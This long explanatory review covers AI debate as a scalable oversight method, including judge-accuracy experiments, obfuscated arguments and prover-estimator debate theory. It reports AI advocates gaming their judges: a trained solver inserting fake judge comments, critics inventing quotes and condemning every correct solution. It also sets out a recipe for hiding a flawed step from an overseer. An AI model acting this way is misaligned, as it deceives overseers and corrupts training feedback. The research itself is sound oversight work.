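| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Carro and colleagues tested eight model judges in all. The remaining two, small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, also became less accurate, but not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance at the usual .05 threshold, so it could be due to chance.

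### A lead on leaderboards and a lead on these questions

Opus 4.5 ranked above the judges on general leaderboards, but on these particular questions it may have had little knowledge that they lacked. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points. If Opus 4.5 alone would have scored 95%, the realistic limit is closer to 10 points, and if it makes the same mistakes as the judge, the judge can gain nothing.

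The study doesn't report how Opus 4.5 would have answered by itself. Carro and colleagues rightly argue that an advocate needs more than accuracy, since one defending a false statement must argue persuasively against what it knows, but the judge can't learn anything from that skill. Elasky and colleagues at least established that their advocates solved more of the same problems than the judges did.

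One question is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, restricting an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel wasn't viable. The advocate for the true statement mentions Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. This fact was decisive for a participant who had never heard of Concorde, but a large language model almost certainly learned it in training.

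Part of the advocates' advantage over people was thus knowledge of facts that a participant could have looked up in minutes if the instructions had allowed it. This makes the human result more like those from hidden-text experiments than the design suggests. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Unlike judges in those experiments, however, their participants had no verified quotes. They had to decide which account of the facts was more believable, and they did so somewhat better than chance.

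Some model judges still had room to improve. GPT-5.2 gave 30 wrong answers out of 198 before the debates and 19 afterwards, a drop of more than a third. These figures overstate the amount of evidence, because the judge saw each debate twice, with the arguments in a different order.

The size of the advocate's lead doesn't explain which judges benefited. GPT-5.2 was among the judges closest to the advocate in general ability, and it improved. Gemma 3 4B was among the furthest behind, and its accuracy fell to chance. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest, in line with Kenton and colleagues' results, that debate works best when the gap is moderate. Human judges are hard to reconcile with this idea, since the researchers presume that the gap was largest for them.

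### Models in place of people

Researchers use model judges because they are cheap and can deliver thousands of verdicts. But in this study, a weaker model judging a stronger one did not behave as a person would when judging a system more capable than people, partly because the models already knew most of the answers.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold a belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They gave half the judges a true belief and half a false one, and accuracy before the debates fell to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant change.

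When Claude Sonnet 4 had been given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. Among the 45 people in the main debate group who really held a false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this gain isn't significant on its own. A model given a false belief in this way is more like an actor than a mistaken person. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough, and it may have given priority to the first instruction.

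These results give a reason to doubt that the failures Kenton and colleagues found with model judges would recur with people. Successes with model judges may not carry over to people either. The people in this study judged short factual claims, and nobody has shown that they would do as well as Opus 4.5 on the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used.

Model judges also matter when they aren't standing in for people, because developers already train models on feedback from other models. In that setting, Gemma 3 4B's loss of 25 points would mean worse training feedback, regardless of how people would have judged. But Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 78.9% of the time after its decline, far more often than people were after their improvement. For questions like these, a developer would get better answers from an unaided model than from people who had read a debate.

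Adding more model judges did not solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of three human verdicts, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Votes among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs brought no significant gain. When copies in panels of three discussed the question, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because these panels varied both the models and the personas, it is unclear which was responsible.

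## Reasoning the judge cannot check

For the programming problems in the previous section, a critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could trace the program to check. Many disputes about reasoning cannot be tested this way. The opponent may have found the error but be unable to make the judge see it, or nobody in the debate may know where the error is.

### Disputes that one quote or test can settle

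Debate is most likely to work when the advocates can narrow a large disagreement to a small fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a long change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for some input. The first model traces the function and arrives at the right value. The reviewer objects to one step of the trace, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

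Verified quotes can settle disputes about a text in the same way. On the logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could point to a grid that was inconsistent with the proposed answer. Judges sometimes ignore a decisive test, as gpt-oss-20B did when its critic named a failing input, but a more careful judge could avoid that mistake without greater expertise.

### When the judge cannot follow the correction

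Some judges reach the wrong answer even though the opponent has explained the error. PrOntoQA, one of the question sets Kenton and colleagues used, tests simple deduction. A question gives general rules and facts such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a statement such as "Fae is not herbivorous" follows.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and in the other the advocate for the correct answer had argued badly. The losing advocate had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use that information.

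Logical errors were much rarer in the 12 wrong verdicts they read from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common falsehoods. The judge's logic caused only one. In six, the dishonest advocate exploited an ambiguous question, and in two, it drew the judge's attention to an incomplete part of the question.

These transcripts show that finding and naming a flaw may not be enough, but they are not evidence about judges weaker than the advocate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the advocate in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, so the same model could identify a flaw when debating and overlook it when judging. Kenton and colleagues chose only debates that had gone wrong, so the 11 in 12 figure does not measure how often the judge failed overall. Each step in a PrOntoQA question is elementary, so the judge might have decided correctly if it had considered the disputed step by itself.

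A correction is harder to follow when it relies on expertise. Suppose an advocate points out that a proof applies a theorem to a function that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A judge who doesn't understand those conditions just hears two experts disagree about whether the function meets them. The advocates can try to break the dispute into simpler questions, but these may require more precision than the judge has. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano mapped out an honest argument about a physics problem. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a simple statement to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

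Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a similar trade-off for a person who questions a single model. Smaller checks are easier, but each additional one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 60%.

Zhang and colleagues show that small checks can still be worthwhile. In their example, a person must confirm the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Five small randomised checks kept both kinds of error within the chosen limits, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. The result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is, and no people took part. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The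 judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem while testing debate between people on physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters could be evasive and steer attention away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers introduced a stricter format. Each debater stated a set of claims, the opponent could object to them, and the debate continued with one disputed claim at a time. Whoever won the final round won the debate.

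Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error and no sign of where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of the many steps contain errors and neither debater knows which. To count as obfuscated, the argument must also leave the honest debater unable to convince the judge that any error would have been found.

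Take an argument with 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and suppose that exactly one is wrong. The honest side knows by other means that the conclusion is false. Asked which step is to blame, it can say only that each has a 2% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks one step at random will find the error 2% of the time. For several different steps,

P(finding the error) = steps checked / 50

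If one step in a 50-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the flaw 20% of the time. To have at least a 95% chance of finding it, the judge has to check 48 steps.

A step that turns out to be right tells the judge very little. If the judge began by thinking that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain the one error, the probability of an error after a successful check is

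0.98 / (0.98 + 1) ≈ 49.5%

After ten successful checks, it is still about 44%. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical, and a dishonest opponent could attack it by insisting it must contain a mistake somewhere.

The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped out an honest physics argument that had around 30 statements with less than half of it expanded. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many errors. If ten of the 50 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, five random checks of a failed argument would find an error about 69% of the time.

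### A recipe for hiding an error

The dishonest debaters did not need to know where their errors were. In a method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater asserts a related statement that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this statement implies the answer, and defends both the statement and the implication in the same way.

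A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and makes two claims:

| | Claim 1: A is true | Claim 2: if A is true, then F is true |
|---|---|---|
| If A is in fact true | Right | Wrong |
| If A is in fact false | Wrong | Right |

In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The two claims together would prove F, so one of them must be wrong, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then support each claim with two more, using a new statement that neither side can settle. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ claims, and exactly one is wrong. With six rounds, checking one claim at random out of 64 would find the wrong one less than 2% of the time.

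The method needs a steady supply of plausible statements whose truth neither debater can determine. If the honest debater finds out whether A is true, it immediately knows which half of the argument contains the error.

A more concrete example is a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

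Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They found no comparable difference between honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

### Why cross-examination doesn't help

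Barnes and Christiano had already developed a form of cross-examination to stop debaters from changing their story. In a debate between AI systems, the experimenters save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate turned to afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so in the human debates the questions went to a teammate who had seen the transcript only up to that statement.

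This works against a debater who exploits ambiguity. If the debater means one thing early on and another later, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. But a debater with an obfuscated argument can answer questions about all 50 steps clearly and consistently, because it can't find the error either, and neither can the saved copy.

The theory behind cross-examination did not account for this because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the error. With such debaters, a judge with limited time could in principle settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially long. If the debaters are limited too, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. An expert may be justifiably confident of much more, for instance because of an intuition formed on many earlier problems.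 But an argument that a layperson can follow may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning, and then the expertise doesn't help to find an error in the argument.

It is unclear how often obfuscation would occur in practice. Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they give no success rate and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters had many simpler tricks.

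Barnes returned to the question in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She thought it plausible that the recipe would not work for arbitrary claims. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### What the two stand-ins reproduce

Hiding a text from the judge rarely produces an obfuscated argument. Both advocates have the text, so if one makes a false claim about it, the other can search for the passage that refutes it. Some honest advocates in Khan and colleagues' study lost because they chose poor quotes, but better advocates could have won with the same story.

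When the source text is hidden, the judge sometimes cannot follow a correction, for example when an answer depends on the whole story and not on a few quotes. But the judge could probably follow it after reading the story.

A weaker judge who sees all the material may still be unable to follow the correction, however long it studies the problem. This makes the weaker-judge pairing better suited to studying such failures. To find out whether they occur, researchers need to look at the questions where the honest advocate identified the error but the judge still decided wrongly. Overall accuracy doesn't separate these from questions where the advocate missed the error.

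The weaker-judge pairing could produce obfuscated arguments too. Copies of one model are about equally good at finding errors, so a debater making a flawed argument doesn't face an opponent who is better at spotting the flaws. But the benchmark questions in these experiments mostly have short solutions, and an opponent can check a grade-school calculation line by line. The way the wrong answers were produced also has little to do with hiding errors. The wrong PrOntoQA answers, for example, contain negated statements throughout, so they have many errors to find, whereas an obfuscated argument has very few.

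On very hard questions such as those in GPQA, both advocates may fail to find the error, often because neither knows the answer. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the honest advocate knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't prove it to the judge.

Elasky and colleagues distinguish their protocol from the theoretical work on obfuscated arguments. The success of the protocol's critics with short programs is therefore no evidence that a critic could find the error in a long argument designed to hide it.

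### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without locating the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which an honest debater can succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. These protocols require the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impossible because the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. If the debaters explore only part of the argument, they can run into obfuscated arguments again.

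Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' later protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the partial exploration but changes who has to find the error. One advocate, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator states a probability that it is.
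2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false. The rules then determine whether the main claim would be true in that case.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for it.
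6. At the lowest level, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

At each level, the prover receives

Reward = w × s × (result − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and the result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The value of s is 1 if the prover said the probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The weight w increases with each level down and reaches 1 at the lowest. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover can also win a small bonus at the start, and its chance of winning is higher the more the estimator believes the prover's answer.

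In the 50-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the one. Every step then has a 98% probability of being right. If the prover picks a step at random and says that 98% is too low, it gains 0.02 when the step is right and loses 0.98 when it is wrong. Its average gain is

(49/50) × 0.02 − (1/50) × 0.98 = 0

Saying "too high" also yields zero on average. The prover could do better only if it knew something about where the error is, and it doesn't.

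The estimator has to describe how the steps depend on one another. If it treated them as independent, a 98% probability for each of the 50 steps would imply a chance of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, that all of them are right. This would contradict its estimate that the argument fails, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every prover, there is an estimator that can do this in general without much more computation than the prover uses. They construct it by repeatedly adjusting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. The estimator therefore only has to be uncertain in a way the prover can't exploit, and it needs no special ability to find errors.

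### Stability

An honest prover should do better, but may not do much better. Suppose all 50 steps of the argument are right, and a dishonest estimator again claims that one is wrong and gives each a 98% probability of being right. The honest prover picks any step, says that 98% is too low, and gains 0.02 when a person confirms the step, compared with the dishonest prover's average of zero. If the person misjudges one step in 50, this advantage disappears.

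Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. In the 50-step argument, a 2% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 50.

Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies show that a drug works, when two thirds of them do. To remove the majority, the estimator would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies. If it treated those studies equally, it would have to give each a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An honest prover can gain much more from an error of 25 percentage points than from one of 2.

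For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the main theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

It also says that a suitable estimator can limit any prover's average reward to the same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one, but the difference can be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/256, and the estimator needs more computation as the margin gets smaller. The bound on that computation also rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so the debaters would have to arrange 50 steps in a tree of small groups.

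The protocol rejects correct answers that have no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The requirement that conclusions should not depend on tiny changes in probability was hard to formulate. The 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using probabilities conditional on other subclaims. In the July 2026 version, three new co-authors corrected the definition by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

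### What the theory assumes

Stability is one of several conditions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, not just the main question. The prover and the estimator must also have similar abilities, for example because they are copies of the same model. Irving explained in the blog post's comments that a much stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against. Most of the experiments with a hidden text or a weaker judge meet the condition of similar abilities, since they use copies of one model on both sides.

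The theory also assumes that the judge's answers at the lowest level are correct. It addresses errors that the advocates can't find, but it doesn't help a judge who can't follow a correction. The PrOntoQA failures are a reason to doubt that judges will always handle even simple steps. When a commenter asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, Irving replied that this could undermine the method and called it "a big issue".

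Researchers disagree about whether the protocol solves the original problem. Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. A judge can always stay safe by refusing to believe any argument that might be obfuscated. She thinks the hard part is accepting correct long, fragile arguments while rejecting incorrect ones, and the protocol rejects both. She would prefer a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch of an argument would contain an error.

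Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they have not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. In 2025, using their earlier definition, they reported that enough independent pieces of evidence would always make a stable argument possible. But a judge who hears three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they are independent or all come from the same source. The dispute is therefore largely about how often, in practice, advocates can support a true answer with evidence that doesn't all fail together.

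### What a suitable experiment would need

Irving wrote in the same discussion that scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped to build sets of questions to probe them.

Telling a model to defend a wrong answer is not enough to produce an error that nobody can find. The model may make an obvious mistake, and it may be able to identify exactly where its argument is weak. Zhang and colleagues used this method in two stress tests, part of a set of simulations on very difficult exam questions in which one language model was the prover and another the verifier. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers.

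To create such an error, an experimenter would need a long argument with a single mistake in a known place. Both advocates should be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong, but neither should be able to locate the mistake. The experimenter can test this by asking each advocate to name the faulty step before any debate. With 50 steps, the advocates should be right about 2% of the time. The experimenter needs to repeat this test for every new model, because a stronger model may find mistakes that an earlier one missed.

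The judge should be able to check any single step but not all of them. It should also see sound arguments of the same length and style as the flawed ones. Otherwise it could score perfectly by rejecting everything that looks complicated, and the results would not show how many correct answers it would reject.

Running each debate twice would help explain the judge's mistakes. In one version, the honest advocate has to find the error itself. In the other, the experimenter tells it where the error is.

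| Judge's verdict when the advocate must find the error | Judge's verdict when the advocate is told where it is | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The advocate could find the error, or the judge didn't need it |
| Wrong | Right | The advocate could not find the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The judge could not follow the correction |

Experimenters could use the formal recipe to build the arguments. Its unsettled statements could be facts that the experimenters know but the advocates can't work out, such as unpublished measurements. The experimenters would reveal a fact only if the judge chose to check the step that depended on it. This would let them control the error precisely, but it would replace difficult reasoning with missing information. A long calculation or proof would be more realistic, but it would be harder to be sure that neither advocate could find the mistake.

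Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposed a task for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The advocates see a textbook proof, and the judge has to decide, without seeing it, whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest advocate could present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge could not identify the textbook's proof by checking the logic. The advocates would have to argue about which approach is more natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

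Barnes also recommended a stricter measure of success. Many debate experiments test whether judges did significantly better than a baseline, which takes a large number of cheap and therefore shallow examples. She preferred to run fewer debates, have well-trained human judges study each case closely, and check whether they reached the correct answer very reliably.

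## Advocates trained to win over their judge

In most of the experiments so far, researchers instructed the advocates to argue for an answer but did not train them on the judge's verdicts. But the 2018 proposal presented debate as a training method, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) stress in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Training makes whatever behaviour won over the judge more likely in later debates.

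Training an advocate to win over a particular judge could teach it what that judge falls for, which neither of the usual stand-ins does. An advocate that has read a hidden story only gains knowledge of the story. A stronger base model may have a general idea of what readers find convincing, but it hasn't seen how this judge decided earlier cases. In their cost estimate, Wells and colleagues put one training run at about 51,000 debates, each with a verdict the advocate can learn from.

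Khan and colleagues imitated a little of this by having a model pick the most persuasive of 16 arguments. But selection works only on arguments that the model already writes. If a trick appears in one argument in 10,000, a sample of 16 has about a 0.16% chance of containing it. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can reach such rare behaviour through many small changes.

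Tricks may also be easier to learn than the task itself. A method for solving one kind of equation helps with few other problems, but a phrase that makes the judge careless may work on all of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests this may be why models trained on a judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on those used in training. Models trained on an answer key lost much more reward on new problems.

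### Why the theory depends on finished training

According to theoretical results about debate, honesty should win once neither advocate could win more often by changing its strategy. These results imply little about two models that have only just been told the rules. The advocate for the correct answer may miss a decisive flaw, and its opponent may lie badly, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' study.

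Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this dependence explicit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They start from the claim that the AI system has become good at the debate game, and only then infer that it is mostly honest. A post of the same name from the UK's AI Security Institute adds further conditions, including good human input and "exploration guarantees", some assurance that training has not overlooked better strategies.

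Fully training the advocates isn't enough either, because they learn to win over the actual judge, who makes errors. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge and exploit it. Training brings advocates closer to the conditions of the theory, but it also makes the judge's weaknesses matter more.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

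Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tested this with QuALITY stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in a version that could read a whole story. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the arguments and quotes. It was the more capable model, so the debaters' only advantage was access to the text.

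The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, needed training first because its probabilities were overconfident and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending the wrong answer. The researchers trained it on the human verdicts that Michael et al. and Khan et al. had collected.

The debaters started by imitating earlier debates, some by people and some by GPT-4, and then learned from debates against themselves. Training compared two speeches for the same side. For each speech, the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate. Training then aimed to make the model prefer speech 1 to speech 2 with probability

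1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's confidence after each speech and γ is a constant. With γ = 10, for example, a speech that leaves the judge 70% confident should be preferred to one that leaves it 50% confident with a probability of 88%. The more usual version of this method records only which speech did better, not by how much. In neither version does the model learn which answer is correct.

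Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training (p < 10⁻⁶). Earlier work that trained debaters on these stories found no significant improvement.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent, but judge accuracy showed no such rise. They then tried a stronger comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither consultant has seen the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides, and less from rebuttal. Even so, accuracy rose with the advocates' skill in debate but not in double consultancy.

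A similar problem has appeared in ordinary training on human feedback, where people are the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators under a time limit. Those evaluators heard no opponent, so the finding shows a risk of one-sided persuasion and doesn't count against debate.

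Four points is a modest gain, though the researchers saw signs that further training would increase it. The judge is a larger source of uncertainty. A small model had to win over a much more capable one that had been prepared for judging, so the result is weak evidence about trained advocates who are both more capable and better informed than their judge.

### Training against a weaker model

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reversed that relationship in August 2026. They wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

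In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged whether the solver's final answers were correct. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the solver could at first, but the solver soon overtook it. The capability gap emerged during training, as it might if a developer used an older model to train a newer one.

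In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic who read the solution and argued against it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the share that rejected it. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement, except in a comparison run where it replaced the judge.

They measured how well the judge told correct solutions from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

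MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects FN correct solutions and TN wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.75, and the judge's MCC is 0.63. If the solver learns a trick that gets 27 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, its reward rises to 0.92 and the MCC falls to 0.05, even though the number of correct solutions is still 70.

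In training without a critic, reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and eventually the solver's accuracy fell too. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

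| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

By the usual formula, debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the top and bottom rows. But this figure is based on the accuracy of the advocate's own solutions rather than the judge's verdicts, so it can't be compared with the ratios from QuALITY. The gain in peak accuracy is only about two points. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

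The researchers also checked whether training had settled. A stable win rate doesn't prove this, since the solver and critic could both be changing at the same pace. They tested versions of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved until roughly a quarter of the way through training, and the solver until about 40% of the way through.

That plateau is not necessarily the point the theory requires. When the researchers used the answer key to train a critic only to classify solutions, it learned the task well, so it had the ability. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or the judge rarely changed its verdict.

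### Taking away the judge's time to think

In some runs, the researchers weakened the judge further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. They still gave it the whole problem and solution, but it was unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

This is a third way to create a gap between advocate and judge, besides hiding a text or choosing a weaker model. The experimenter knows exactly what the judge has lost, can restore it, and could vary how much is removed, as with a hidden text. The judge has all the material but lacks reasoning, as with a weaker model. It also keeps everything it learned in training, so the comparison between the strong and weakened judge is unusually clean.

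The handicap has a drawback for the same reason. A judge that fails because it had no time to work through a calculation might succeed with more time. It is more like a competent supervisor in a hurry, such as Parrish and colleagues' readers, who had 90 seconds, than a supervisor who could study the argument for a week and still not follow it.

The weakened judge deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also answer the critic. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, this extra turn had shown no benefit.

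In the shorter debates, the critic learned to make up quotes or falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic seldom examined the mathematics, and its valid points were almost always about copying mistakes.

The judge had both the problem and the solution, so it could have checked the quotes itself. The software in Khan and colleagues' experiment would have marked these invented quotes as unverified. A quote checker is therefore useful even when nothing is hidden, because a judge with access to a text may not look at it. It would also be realistic here, since anyone training a model on its written solutions can search them.

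When the solver was allowed to reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details than it had without the reply. The researchers see this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but admit that the behaviour of both sides was "not what we would have hoped for".

### Critics who object to everything

Even with the ordinary judge, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

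A critic that wins nearly every time is easy to notice even without an answer key, but a smaller distortion would be harder to detect.

Wells and colleagues had the same problem. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With this judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key, as they had expected. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic could add little.

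In the longer version of the debate, the smaller judge became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that the solver kept improving before such a judge. But the solver only needs correct answers to do better than wrong ones. Its incentive to be right is

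P(accepted if correct) − P(accepted if wrong)

A judge who accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but being right still raises the solver's chance of reward by 15 percentage points. The incentive to be right disappears only when the critic persuades the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often.

If a developer wants only the solver's answers, a dishonest critic may be tolerable as long as this difference remains. Wells and colleagues consider this argument but also say judge hacking may be their most important observation. They are cautious about the gain in accuracy, which comes from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate instructions than into the baseline's.

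They blame the critic's behaviour on two rules: it is rewarded only for rejections, and it speaks last. Both rules also applied in DeepMind's shorter debates, where the ordinary judge performed much better. Length may explain the difference, since Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per message, several times the length of DeepMind's critiques, but the judges and problems also differed. The DeepMind researchers add that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and think this is why that team restricted its reasoning.

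### Errors that an advocate can steer towards

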